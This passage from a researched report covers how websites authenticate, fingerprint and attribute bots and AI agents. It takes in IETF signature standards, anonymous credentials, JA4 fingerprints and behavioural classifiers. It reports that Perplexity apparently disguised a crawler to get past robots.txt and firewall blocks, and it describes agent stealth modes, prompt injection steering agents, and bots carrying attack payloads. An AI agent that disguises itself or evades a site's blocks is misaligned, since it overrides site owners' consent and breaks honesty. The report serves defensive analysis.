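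An earlier *DRAFT Charter* warned against new "choke points" around the identity of clients other than browsers. The approved charter more mildly asks the group to take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks", though it also promises a document that will address effects on the web's openness.

The disagreement became public twelve days later in Montréal, when several participants asked what problem the group was trying to solve. The chairs skipped the detailed proposals and reviewed the background instead. According to the IETF's minutes, David Schinazi, one of the chairs, conceded that "perhaps we jumped the gun" and that they should have held another preparatory session. A draft of use cases followed in April 2026.

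The charter gave the group until April 30, 2026 to send the IETF's steering group its specifications for authenticating bots and for conveying information about them. Operational advice was due by August 31. The group missed the April deadline and did not adopt Meunier and Major's protocol draft until September 1. In early September, the IETF still listed no document for any of these milestones.

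Cloudflare added signatures to its verified-bots programme on July 1, 2025, according to Crawlbase (2026), a company that sells web scraping. By the time the working group adopted the draft, sites had been relying on earlier versions for more than a year. Any change now has to account for existing signers, so Meunier and Major still let sites accept the old format.

### From a verified name to a trusted one

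Since anybody can publish a key, a valid signature from an unfamiliar URL gives a site little reason to trust the sender. Cloudflare deals with this by keeping a list. To apply, an operator publishes its key directory, signs the directory's responses with each key to prove it holds the keys, and submits the URL through Cloudflare's Verified Bots form. The operator must also sign its bot's requests and, for the verified-bots list, follow Cloudflare's policy. By August 2026, a preview of Cloudflare's documentation referred to "verified bots and agents", so the signed agents category may be getting a new name.

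A site that verifies signatures itself doesn't need this list. But a bot that wants Cloudflare's customers to recognize it has good reason to register with Cloudflare first. Anchor has registered with both Cloudflare and Fingerprint.

Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a more open arrangement. Guerreiro and Meunier work for Cloudflare and Kirazci for Amazon. Each operator would publish a "card" describing its bot, such as this one for an invented crawler:

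```
{
  "client_id": "https://bot.example/card",
  "client_name": "ExampleBot",
  "contacts": ["mailto:crawling@bot.example"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://bot.example/keys.json",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "rfc9309-product-token": "ExampleBot",
    "trigger": "crawler",
    "purpose": "search",
    "rate-expectation": "max=5rps"
  }
}
```

The `client_id` is the card's own address, and `jwks_uri` is the location of the keys. The product token is the name the bot looks for in robots.txt. The last three fields describe a crawler that runs by itself, collects pages for search, and expects to send at most five requests a second. A site could compare these statements with its logs and write to the contact address if they didn't match. The draft has not settled the format of the rate field.

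The operator writes all of this itself, so a card is only as trustworthy as its author. A site that fetches a card must check that `client_id` matches the address the card came from, which catches an exact copy of another operator's card. An impostor could still copy the famous name and logo, substitute its own keys, and change `client_id` to its own address. That card would pass the check, and only its address would show that it was fake.

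In this proposal, a registry is a list of addresses of such cards. Anyone can host one, for example as a file on GitHub, and it can be private. If it lists only addresses, sites still fetch the keys from the operators, so the registry's keeper can leave a bot out but can't sign in its name. Sites could combine several registries or write their own. Whether a site should trust an entry depends on what the keeper checked before adding it.

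Elimelech, citing Cloudflare, reports that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both use Web Bot Auth to authenticate shopping agents. The payment schemes must establish separately that the cardholder approved the purchase.

### The dispute over gatekeepers

In Montréal, Daniel Gillmor asked the group to imagine that Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, ran a bot to check what prices a shop shows to anonymous customers. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could show it a different price or block it. Samuel Schlesinger found the example very compelling and said it would be a bad outcome if the standard let a site block Consumer Reports. Eric Rescorla, an author of TLS, the web's encryption standard, said he did not "want to kill anonymous browsing", according to the IETF's minutes. Kevin O'Connor expected the overall effect on the web to be negative.

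The protocol doesn't require Consumer Reports to sign. Meunier and Major acknowledge that signing reduces anonymity and advise an agent that doesn't want to identify itself to use something else. They add that their draft gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently, but sites can do so without support from a standard. Elimelech quotes a 2025 session at the World Wide Web Consortium, another standards body, on "the implication" that clients which don't authenticate "may be blocked".

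So far, there is little sign of this with ordinary page requests, since few of the popular sites that Chen and colleagues tested refused an unknown bot. Sites have more reason to require a signature at sign-in and checkout, which the test did not cover.

Critics also fear that signing will favour large companies. Gillmor thought that if sites and bots kept up their cat-and-mouse game anyway, the overall effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper expected commercial operators to be fine and wanted the group to focus on well-meaning independent ones with little money. She also doubted that identity was a good guide to behaviour. Nottingham, who had made the case for the work in Madrid, also saw "the risk of bot centralization", because bots build up reputations over time and a new crawler would start with none.

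Hammad Tariq, who attended the Montréal meeting and then wrote about it, calls the technical implementation "sound" but worries that a few delivery networks will control how it works in practice. According to Elimelech, he compares them to certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' encryption keys. Those companies now record the certificates they issue in public logs, so outsiders can spot mistakes. Tariq wants similar logs for bots, to prevent "secret exclusions". Cloudflare's directory already shows bots that the company recognises, but a log would also have to record the bots it rejects or removes to do what Tariq wants.

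Supporters answer that the existing system is harder on small operators. Meunier told the meeting that he and his colleagues were trying to "get bots fair access to the internet". With signatures, a start-up can run its crawler on a rented machine instead of buying its own block of IP addresses. It needs only a key and a web address where it can publish the key, and no central registry has to approve it. *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026) proposes shared hosting for operators without a suitable web address, though that would add another company to depend on.

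A bot can easily make itself recognisable by signing its requests, but critics mostly object to the difficulty of being accepted, which signing doesn't remove. A start-up might publish its key in an afternoon, but its bot would still be unknown to Cloudflare's customers until Cloudflare lists it or each customer adds it. The start-up is no worse off than it would be without a key, unless sites begin to treat unsigned and unlisted bots more harshly because the well-known ones now sign.

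Signatures make it easier for sites to charge bots, because a site has to know whom to bill. Crawlbase points out that Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default, and started a trial of charging them per visit, on the same day it added signatures to its programme. The shared date doesn't prove a motive, and Crawlbase is a scraping company with an interest in open access. Tariq has a similar concern about TollBit and Skyfire, two companies building billing systems on top of bot identity.

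### Authentication without a name

Rescorla suggested in Montréal that the group ask how to protect sites from heavy bot traffic, instead of how to tell one bot from another. He later worked this out with Richard Barnes of Cisco. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, argue that identifying every bot would let government sites block bots that track law enforcement, and let housing or job sites block bots that look for discrimination. Their system would let a bot show that somebody has vetted it without revealing which bot it is:

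1. The bot registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether it meets a published policy. The policy might require a registered company or a payment of $100.
2. The anchor gives the bot a signed endorsement.
3. At a new site, the bot uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that it holds a valid endorsement without revealing which one.
4. The site, or a service that works with it, gives the bot an anonymous credential with a usage limit.
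5. The bot presents the credential with later requests until it reaches the limit.

To stop a bot from collecting many credentials with one endorsement, the proof includes a code tied to the site's domain and the current time period. If the bot applies again in the same period, the site sees the same code and can refuse. The code is different at each site, so sites can't use it to link the bot's visits.

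A site can limit each bot's traffic this way, or admit only bots that meet a certain policy. It can't block one particular bot, audit its behaviour, or match it to a name in robots.txt. The system also doesn't help a site tell GPTBot from an impostor, because the credential identifies only the anchor.

A bot is still easy to recognise if it connects from its operator's published addresses, and if its anchor has only three customers, a site can narrow it down to those three. The system would give the most anonymity to small bots that share addresses with many others and use a popular anchor.

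It also needs its own gatekeepers. Rescorla and Barnes want bots to need only a few credentials for most of the web, which is easiest if there are few anchors. A large delivery network could run an anchor and refuse to register individual bots. But it couldn't easily block a bot for a single customer, because it wouldn't recognise that bot when the bot visited.

The two camps overlap more than the Montréal session suggests. The draft builds on a design by Schlesinger, Dennis Jackson and Meunier, and Meunier also co-wrote the signing protocol. The IETF scheduled 40 minutes for each approach at the group's July 2026 meeting.

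The anonymous system is at an earlier stage, and Rescorla and Barnes warn that it has not had much security analysis. Cheap registration would weaken its limits. If a site allowed 1,000 requests per credential and an anchor charged $100 per registration, a scraper could register ten times and get 10,000 requests for $1,000. The anchor's endorsements would also work at other sites, so the cost per site would soon be small. Rescorla and Barnes add that abuse such as credential stuffing would be harder to detect among anonymous clients, though sites could still use existing evidence such as the visitor's IP address.

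## Recognising a client by its fingerprint and behaviour

Many requests have no signature and come from an address that no AI company lists. They may come from an impostor, an agent on somebody's laptop, or a person. The site can often still tell what kind of software made the request from how the client connects, what it sends and how it uses the pages, but it can rarely tell who was running it.

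### The network

Commercial databases list who runs the network a visitor's address belongs to, whether the address is in a data centre, and whether it has a record of abuse. Fayolle and colleagues looked up the addresses of several browsing agents in one such database. ChatGPT agent always came from a single network, and the database listed 88% of its addresses as being in data centres. The cloud versions of two other agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, came from 35 and 34 networks. Only 1 to 2% of their addresses were in data centres, because both services route requests through home connections.

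A data-centre address therefore suggests a program, but a home address doesn't suggest a person, since agents on users' own computers have one too.

### The opening message: JA4

JA4, a method from the security company FoxIO, condenses the opening message of an encrypted connection, with its lists of encryption methods (ciphers) and options (extensions), into a short string. Chrome 144 produced this one:

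```
t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_d8a2da3f94cd
```

Peakhour explains how to read such a string:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `t` | The connection uses TCP (`q` would mean QUIC, which HTTP/3 uses) |
| `13` | The encryption protocol is TLS 1.3 |
| `d` | The client named the domain it wants |
| `15` | It supports 15 ciphers |
| `16` | It sent 16 extensions |
| `h2` | It proposes to speak HTTP/2 |
| `8daaf6152771` | A hash of the sorted ciphers |
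| `d8a2da3f94cd` | A hash of the sorted extensions and the signature methods |

JA4 sorts the lists because Google made Chrome shuffle its extensions in 2023. The older method, JA3, kept the original order, so the same browser then got a new fingerprint each time it connected. Splitting the string into three parts also helps to track a client that changes some of its details. FoxIO describes a scanner that offers only one cipher and keeps changing it. Only the middle part of its JA4 changes, so GreyNoise can still follow it using the other two.

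The following values come from the tests by Fayolle and colleagues:

| Client | JA4 |
|---|---|
| Chrome 144, used by a person | t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_d8a2da3f94cd |
| Claude for Chrome | t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_d8a2da3f94cd |
| ChatGPT agent | t13d2812h2_a01be8c064b6_ef4b9b248d72 |
| cURL, a download program | t13d3012h2_1d37bd780c83_882d495ac381 |
| wget, another one | t13d751100_479067518aa3_fb8d5ffd48c1 |

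Most of these clients have more than one JA4, since a QUIC connection or a resumed session gives a different string. A script that identifies itself as Chrome but sends cURL's opening message is easy to catch. Claude for Chrome, an extension that works inside the user's browser, sends exactly what the browser sends, so JA4 can't distinguish its traffic from the user's.

A site behind a delivery network never receives the visitor's opening message, because the visitor's encrypted connection ends at that network, so the site has to get the JA4 fingerprint from the network. FoxIO lists Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly among the companies that support JA4.

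### The headers: JA4H

JA4H similarly fingerprints the HTTP request. 0xbdb's *Dissecting JA4H for improved Sliver C2 detections* describes its four parts. The first records the method, the HTTP version, the number of headers, whether the request has a cookie, and whether it has a referrer (the page the visitor came from). The second is a hash of the headers in the order the client sent them. The third covers the names of the cookies, and the fourth covers their names and values.

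One malware program on FoxIO's list has a JA4H that begins `ge11cn02`, which stands for a GET request over HTTP/1.1 with a cookie, no referrer and two other headers. A real browser sends many more headers, so a client with this JA4H could not pass as Chrome for long.

JA4H doesn't show whether an AI model is choosing the actions. *Proof-of-Agentness* compared ordinary scripts with AI agents that used the same browser tools and found that both had the same JA4 and the same first two parts of JA4H.

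### Traits of the browser

If the client runs JavaScript, a script on the page can read dozens of traits, such as the screen size, fonts, time zone, number of processor cores and permission settings. Together these form a browser fingerprint. ChatGPT agent, for example, reported a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a separate study, found the same two values.

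This layer is of little use against a false GPTBot or ClaudeBot. Most of the crawlers that visited Fayolle and colleagues' sites uninvited didn't run JavaScript, so the sites could collect only network, TLS and header data about them. The researchers also excluded the ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity assistants from their tests because these typically fetched pages with simple requests, much as cURL does.

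### How well the layers work together

Fayolle and colleagues set up nine test sites with various defences against bots, plus one with none. In January and February 2026 they sent 12 tools to these sites: three download programs, three tools for automating browsers, and six browsing agents. They also visited the sites themselves. Of 1,449 visits, 1,383 were usable, and these produced 21 distinct JA4 values.

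The researchers then trained a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones) on 80% of the visits and used it to identify the tool behind each remaining visit. They left out the download programs, which don't run JavaScript.

| Evidence | Visits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| JA4 alone | 45.4% |
| Network alone | 59.6% |
| Network and JA4 | 80.6% |
| Browser traits alone | 93.1% |
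| All three | 99.3% |

With all three layers, the classifier distinguished every agent from the human visitors and the other agents almost without error. A real site should expect worse results. The researchers made the 40 human visits themselves, on the same two Linux machines that ran the local tools, and trained and tested the classifier on the same software versions. Real visitors have thousands of configurations that no classifier has seen.

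Websites may still fail to stop an agent that can be recognised. Two of the six agents got through the defences on all nine protected sites.

To find which traits identify a tool, the researchers gave each value of a trait a V-score. The V-score is *p* × (1 − *q*), where *p* is the share of the tool's visits with that value and *q* is the share of other tools' visits with it. Suppose 80% of an agent's visits report 13 processor cores, and 5% of other tools' visits do. That value's V-score is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If the agent's remaining visits report 8 cores, as do 60% of other tools' visits, that value scores 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The trait's A-score for this agent is the sum of these V-scores, 0.84.

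The A-score is the chance that a random visit from the tool and a random visit from the others differ on a given trait. A trait can therefore score high even if it can't separate two particular clients. For example, JA4 scored 0.82 for Chrome used by people and 0.86 for Claude for Chrome, although both produced the same three fingerprints.

### When stealth backfires

Some agents have a stealth mode meant to hide signs of automation, but it often made them easier to detect. The database flagged 98% of Browser Use's addresses for abuse in stealth mode, compared with 2% in the ordinary cloud mode. Crawl4AI, an AI crawler that drives a real browser, gave a false browser version in its user agent string, but a script on the page could still read the true one.

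Stealth helped in one case, when Crawl4AI's stealth mode got past Cloudflare's free bot blocking, which had stopped its ordinary mode. But two other defences that had let the ordinary mode through blocked the stealth mode.

A contradiction between two layers is better evidence than one strange value. A person may well have an odd screen size, but an ordinary browser is unlikely to report two different versions of itself.

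### How visitors type, scroll and update

Wang and colleagues compared seven browsing agents with 56 students as each booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site. They measured their classifiers by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses visits or assigns them to the wrong visitor. Classifiers using only browser traits scored about 0.8, partly because OpenAI's Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical fingerprints on the same Mac. Classifiers using typing, scrolling and mouse movements scored 0.999.

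Several agents pasted text instead of typing it. Those that normally typed key by key did so much faster and more evenly than the students, with an average of 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys. ChatGPT agent sometimes reported that it was on a Mac but pasted with Ctrl+V, which is not the Mac shortcut.

Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven agents, while the researchers' classifier caught them all. The classifier had an advantage, because the researchers had trained it on these agents doing these tasks. The agents' habits can also change easily. Claude for Chrome switched from pasting to typing when instructed to.

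The evidence was simpler in a case from a live site. Pogorelec reports that in September 2026, the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent, a telecom carrier began receiving a new stream of automated traffic. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The automated visitors signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts, but identified themselves as an ordinary desktop browser.

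When a new version of the browser then came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but this traffic went from almost none to around 98% on the new version in about 48 hours. Thousands of separate people don't update that quickly, so the visits very probably came from a fleet of cloud browsers run by one operator. The update doesn't identify the operator, though the timing of the launch suggests who it was. More than 270,000 of the transactions scored as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring.

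Sometimes a site can act without knowing who the visitor is. If visits go only to the sign-in page and always fail to sign in, like the 414,210 at the marketplace, Cequence advises sites to treat them as abuse whatever name the visitor gives. Cequence also suggests keeping extra checks for sensitive actions, such as payments and changes to account control, so a genuine agent that signs in once and pays a bill would face one only at the payment.

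Cequence also says that its behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at a consumer brand in 31 days. About 82% of this traffic had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. *What the Rest of the Industry Isn't Telling You* (Siefker, 2026) appears to describe the same case, since it gives the same number of attempts over the same period. Siefker, a sales executive at Cequence, calls it an attack but says that real users made some of the requests through home-automation platforms and AI assistants. Some of these users may have been customers trying to reach their own accounts with tools the brand hadn't approved. The 82% figure shows that the two detection methods classified most of the traffic differently, but not that the behavioural one was always right.

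### Planting text to see who repeats it

Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, traced scrapers through the page content that chatbots later repeated. They put up 20 websites about invented people and companies, and served each visitor a different version. In a simplified example, one visitor reads that Alice is from New York and likes ice cream, and another reads that she is from Los Angeles and likes pie. After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot answered "Los Angeles" and "pie", its information had probably come through the second visitor.

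The researchers treated each combination of user agent string and network as one visitor. A site had 592 visitors on average, and the smallest pool of planted values had 4,761 entries. If a chatbot guessed at random from that pool, its answer would match some visitor's value about 12% of the time (592 / 4,761). Two guesses would both match the same visitor about once in 38,000 times (592 / 4,761²), so the researchers ignored single matches.

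The researchers found sources for 18 of the 22 chatbots. Many were crawlers that the companies acknowledge, such as OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT, which suggests that the method works. Six chatbots, including Grok and Kimi, repeated text that the sites had served to visitors with ordinary browser names. By the researchers' count, ten repeated text served to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Claude's answers, for example, contained text that Brave's crawler had received. A site that blocks every AI company's crawler can therefore still appear in a chatbot's answers through a search engine.

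This method could help with impersonation because it doesn't rely on the name a visitor gives. If text served only to a false "ClaudeBot" appeared in another company's chatbot, that would link the impostor to the company, although the company might have bought the data from somebody else. But the method is slow, and a real site would have to plant text that doesn't mislead its readers. It also can't trace impostors who are looking for passwords, since the pages they fetch are unlikely to reach a chatbot.

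### Testing for a language model

In October 2026, *Proof-of-Agentness* proposed that sites test whether a language model is taking part in a visit. The test is meant to admit AI agents to services built for them and keep out simple scripts that submit junk. The site sends the visitor a report of about 600 to 1,100 words and a question about it, such as which of two substances had the higher measurement. The program that wrote the report already has the answer.

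Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, while two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. The better script would pass within five attempts 69% of the time (1 − 0.79⁵) if its chances were the same at each attempt. If a site required three correct answers in a row, that script would pass a single run 0.9% of the time (0.21³), but the site would also turn away about 10% of genuine models (1 − 0.965³). A model uses about 1,650 tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies charge) to answer each question, and typically takes a few seconds.

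Passing the test doesn't show who the visitor is. An impostor that uses a language model could pass under any name, and the real GPTBot might well fail, since it only has to download pages. A script could also use a model for the test and then continue without it.

The same study tried to recognise agents from their browser traits, clicks, scrolling and timing, without giving them a test. Four classifiers told people, scripts and agents apart with an average accuracy of 95.8%, but only 12 people took part.

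### Copied and outdated fingerprints

To check whether a crawler is what it claims to be, a site can record the JA4 and JA4H fingerprints of visits that pass the address check, then compare later visits with them. If a visitor calling itself "ClaudeBot" comes from an unlisted address and has an unfamiliar fingerprint, it is probably an impostor. If the address is unlisted but the fingerprint is familiar, the address list may be out of date, or an impostor may have copied the fingerprint.

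An impostor can copy a fingerprint because the client writes its own opening message and headers. To copy a browser's fingerprint, the impostor can run the browser itself. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, Chrome had the same JA4 values whether a person or Selenium, an automation tool, controlled it. A shared fingerprint can show that many visits used the same software, as it did for the scanners that GreyNoise observed, but it is weak evidence of who is responsible, because unrelated people can use the same program.

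Fingerprints also go out of date. FoxIO warns that they change about once a year as programs update their encryption libraries. One of its sample fingerprints for Chrome ends in 02713d6af862, but Chrome 144 sends a slightly different set of extensions, so its fingerprint ends in d8a2da3f94cd. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, only Browser Use's cloud browsers still had the fingerprint from FoxIO's list. A site that recognised Chrome only by that list would have let Browser Use's agent in while blocking people who were using Chrome 144.

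Collecting these traits can reduce people's privacy, because a site can use a browser fingerprint to recognise a returning person without storing anything on their computer. The 56 students in the study by Wang and colleagues produced 57 different fingerprints, although the most common one accounted for an eighth of their visits. Behavioural checks intrude more on privacy, because the site has to record how people type and move the mouse.

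An agent's behaviour can also reveal which language model it runs on. This puts users at risk, because a malicious site could choose an attack known to work on that model. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, had 14 models browse through the same control software and trained a classifier on their clicks, scrolls and timing. Its F1 for individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.96, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing. The classifier did little better than chance when the models used different control software, unless its training included visits from both kinds. Random delays between actions also hid the models, but only until the researchers retrained the classifier on delayed visits.

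## Working out who was responsible

Suppose a hotel takes 300 bookings under the name of a well-known browsing agent, and no guests arrive. There are four possible explanations:

- An impostor used the agent's name.
- The operator was at fault, for example because a bug made the agent repeat one booking.
- Somebody steered the real agent. Its user may have wanted to hurt the hotel, or a web page may have contained planted text that the agent took for an instruction (a "prompt injection").
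- Somebody stole the operator's signing key or a customer's account.

According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), investigators need to find out which system was responsible and on whose authority it acted. Address checks and signatures help identify the system, but they reveal little about who authorized its actions.

The table shows what the hotel could expect to find if the agent's operator publishes its addresses and signs every request:

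| Explanation | Address | Signature | Fingerprint | Behaviour | Operator's own logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor | Unlisted | Missing or invalid | Often different | Often unlike the agent's | No such request |
| Operator's fault | Listed | Valid | The agent's | Same fault at many sites | A request that no user wanted |
| Malicious user | Listed | Valid | The agent's | Serves one user's aim | The user's instruction |
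| Planted text | Listed | Valid | The agent's | Departs from the user's task | The text, and a user who asked for something else |
| Stolen key | Usually unlisted | Valid | Often different | Often unlike the agent's | No such request |
| Stolen account | Listed | Valid | The agent's | Unlike the account's past | A request that the account's owner denies |

In four of the six rows, the address, signature and fingerprint are all genuine. If the bookings pass every identity check, the hotel can rule out an ordinary impostor, but the other three explanations remain.

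Requests signed with a stolen key have a valid signature but usually come from an address that isn't the operator's, which can reveal the theft. Requests that reuse a captured signature look much the same. This check doesn't work if the operator has no fixed addresses.

The agent's behaviour can narrow the possibilities further. A bug should cause phantom bookings at many hotels, while a rival with a grudge would probably pick one. But the hotel needs the operator's logs to learn what the user asked for and what the agent had read. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the same problem for victims of scams, scraping and attacks by agents: they see the harmful interaction but have no direct way to connect it to the person responsible.

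Attackers could realistically steal an agent's secrets. HUMAN Security analysed traffic from publicly exposed installations of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on one's own machine. Some of these agents were guessing directory names on other websites at high speed, as attackers do to find hidden files. Malware adapted to steal the secrets in their configuration targeted others. A website that receives such traffic can't tell whether the agent's instructions came from its owner or an intruder.

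### Cloudflare and Perplexity

The table applies only when the operator labels its requests. If it doesn't, the site has no name to verify and has to infer who sent them from other evidence. Cloudflare tried this in August 2025, when it accused Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, of disguising its crawler to get around blocks.

Corral, Singhal and colleagues write in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that the investigation began with complaints from Cloudflare's customers. These customers had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and set firewall rules against both of its declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. The firewall was blocking the two bots, but Perplexity could still get the content.

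Cloudflare then bought several new domains. No search engine had indexed them, and Cloudflare had not made them public anywhere a crawler could discover them. It disallowed all bots in robots.txt, added firewall rules against Perplexity's declared crawlers, and asked Perplexity about the domains. Perplexity gave detailed answers about what was on them.

Cloudflare reported two kinds of traffic from Perplexity:

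| | Declared | Undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| User agent string | Perplexity-User | Chrome 124 on a Mac |
| Requests per day | 20–25 million | 3–6 million |

The undeclared requests came from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges, and the addresses and networks changed in response to blocks. Cloudflare saw this activity across tens of thousands of domains. It said it had fingerprinted the crawler with "a combination of machine learning and network signals", but did not publish the fingerprint. When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared requests too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and drew on other websites.

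For comparison, Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User read the ban in robots.txt and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the ban but showed a block page, ChatGPT-User stopped again, and no other visitor came to fetch the page in its place.

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its verified bots and added the undeclared crawler to a blocking rule available to all customers, including those on the free plan.

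Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) replied that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed the 3 to 6 million daily requests to Perplexity, and that they were unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out browsers in the cloud. Perplexity admitted using BrowserBase for "highly specialized tasks", but said these accounted for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It accused Cloudflare of either wanting publicity or failing at basic traffic analysis, and said Cloudflare had declined to answer its questions about the method.

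Perplexity also argued that its assistant is not a crawler. It said the assistant fetches a page to answer a user's question and doesn't store the page or train on it. It pointed out that Google's user-triggered fetchers also put the user's request ahead of robots.txt.

Cloudflare made two claims, and the evidence for one is much stronger than for the other. The test strongly supports the claim that Perplexity obtained pages from sites that had refused its bots. The pages were on new, unindexed domains, so the answers could hardly have come from a search engine's copy, and the ChatGPT comparison shows that an assistant can respect the same refusal. Perplexity didn't mention the test domains in its reply. Its BrowserBase defence doesn't explain the test results, since 45,000 requests a day is far more than it would need to read a few test pages. If Perplexity read them through a rented browser,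 it still got around the block.

The argument about user requests is somewhat persuasive as a reason to ignore robots.txt, and OpenAI now takes a similar view of ChatGPT-User. But Cloudflare's customers had also blocked Perplexity's bots at the firewall, and a user's question doesn't give an assistant the right to disguise itself to get past that block.

Perplexity may well be right to dispute Cloudflare's other claim, the figure of 3 to 6 million requests a day. TollBit (2025) describes BrowserBase as one of the services that rent cloud browsers to AI developers, and these browsers look to publishers like ordinary Chromium visitors. If Cloudflare took a fingerprint from its test visits and then counted all matching traffic, it could have attributed the requests of BrowserBase's other customers to Perplexity. By Perplexity's figures, Cloudflare overstated the volume at least 67-fold (3 million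 divided by 45,000). Neither company published enough data to settle this, though BrowserBase's billing records probably could.

The user agent string doesn't help identify who sent a request. DataDome's *The Great Masquerade* (2025) describes a test in which a researcher asked xAI's Grok to fetch one page from a website set up for the purpose. The site logged 16 requests from 12 IP addresses, some of them home connections, and none of the requests included Grok's name. One of the user agent strings was for Chrome 124 on a Mac, and matched the one Cloudflare linked to Perplexity except for a missing ".0" in the version number.

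Even in the Grok test, some of the attribution is uncertain. Seven of the requests arrived within a second, were labeled as coming from a generic program written in Go, and went to the site's root directory. DataDome thinks Grok was mapping the site, but an unrelated scanner that happened to find the new site would leave the same log entries. Willison's mistaken accusation against ChatGPT agent also began with visits at a suspicious moment.

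Cloudflare's test avoided this problem by checking the answers as well as the log, but answers alone don't show who fetched the text. PPC Land reports that Reddit once created a post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's answers contained it within hours. Perplexity had the text, but it could have come from a company that scrapes Google's search results. That route is much less likely in Cloudflare's test because its domains were in no search index.

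On the whole, Cloudflare had good reason to remove Perplexity from its list of verified bots, since bots must identify themselves honestly to be on it. However, Cloudflare did not publish good evidence for its traffic figure.

### Genuine agents in the wrong hands

DataDome's *Double Agents* (2026) describes a case in which the browser was probably genuine but its user was misusing it. Somebody used Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, on the sign-up page of a financial services company. Within a single session, the browser sent a request every 6 to 8 seconds for minutes on end. That is slow enough to avoid simple rate limits but still amounts to 75 to 100 requests in ten minutes. DataDome concludes that the user was probably trying to register fake accounts for later abuse.

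Checking the IP address would not have helped identify Comet. According to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), Comet appears to request pages from the user's own computer and sends Chrome's user agent string, so its visits look like those of a person at home. DataDome presumably recognised it by other traits.

DataDome argues that a legitimate AI browser doesn't keep clicking a sign-up button like this, but it might if the form rejected an entry and the agent kept retrying. The company could distinguish a retrying agent from someone creating fake accounts by checking what the browser submitted. A new name and email address each time would point to fake accounts, while the same details repeated would point to an agent stuck in a loop, which is closer to an operator's fault.

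In three other cases, well-known bots sent attack code from addresses that DataDome recognised as genuine:

| Bot | Target | What the request contained |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity-User | An electronics shop | A script that would open a box reading "12" if the page was vulnerable |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | A tourism website | A similar script, inside a link for a guestbook form |
| GPTBot | A financial news site | A command telling the database to wait 15 seconds |

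DataDome believes attackers used the bots as cover because sites trust them. This is plausible for Perplexity-User, which fetches links for Perplexity's users. Somebody could have pasted the prepared link into Perplexity and asked for a summary.

It is much less convincing for GPTBot. An attacker uses the database command to measure the delay. If the page takes 15 seconds longer to load, the database has run the command. But only the client that makes the request can time it, and GPTBot doesn't report loading times to outsiders. It is also a training crawler, so users don't direct it. More likely, it followed a link that somebody's scanning had left on the web, much as Bingbot may have done when it searched a recipe site for bank names.

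Perplexity's logs could therefore show which account supplied the link, whereas OpenAI's might show only the page where GPTBot found it.

### People posing as agents

Attribution can also go wrong when a person poses as an AI. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026, and became famous within days. Its agents seemed to be founding a religion, discussing their own consciousness and declaring hostility to humanity.

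The security company Wiz looked at the site that same week. Its report, *Hacking Moltbook*, explains that anybody could post as an "agent" with an ordinary POST request, and that Moltbook had no way to check that an agent was an AI. The 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each.

Moltbook had also left its database open to anyone who found a key in the site's code. The database contained every agent's authentication token, so an outsider could post as any agent. Wiz was also able to edit an existing post. Moltbook fixed the last of these flaws about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. A valid token therefore provides almost no evidence of who wrote anything posted before then. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli of Wiz said nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one.

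Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two by timing. OpenClaw, the software behind Moltbook's agents, wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while a person who tells it to post will do so at odd times. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation,

CoV = *σ* / *μ*,

where *μ* is the average interval between an account's posts and *σ* is the standard deviation of the intervals. For intervals of 3, 4, 5 and 4 hours, *μ* is 4, *σ* is about 0.7 and the CoV is 0.18. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were human-influenced. The rest were in between.

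Li also traced six of the viral stories. None began with a clearly autonomous agent, and four showed signs of human involvement.

The percentages are less certain than they look because Moltbook was offline for 44 hours in the middle of the study. An agent that posted every 4 hours except during the shutdown might have nine intervals of 4 hours and one of 44. Its average interval would be 8 hours, with a standard deviation of 12 hours and a CoV of 1.5. The agent would therefore count as human-influenced unless the calculation left out the shutdown.

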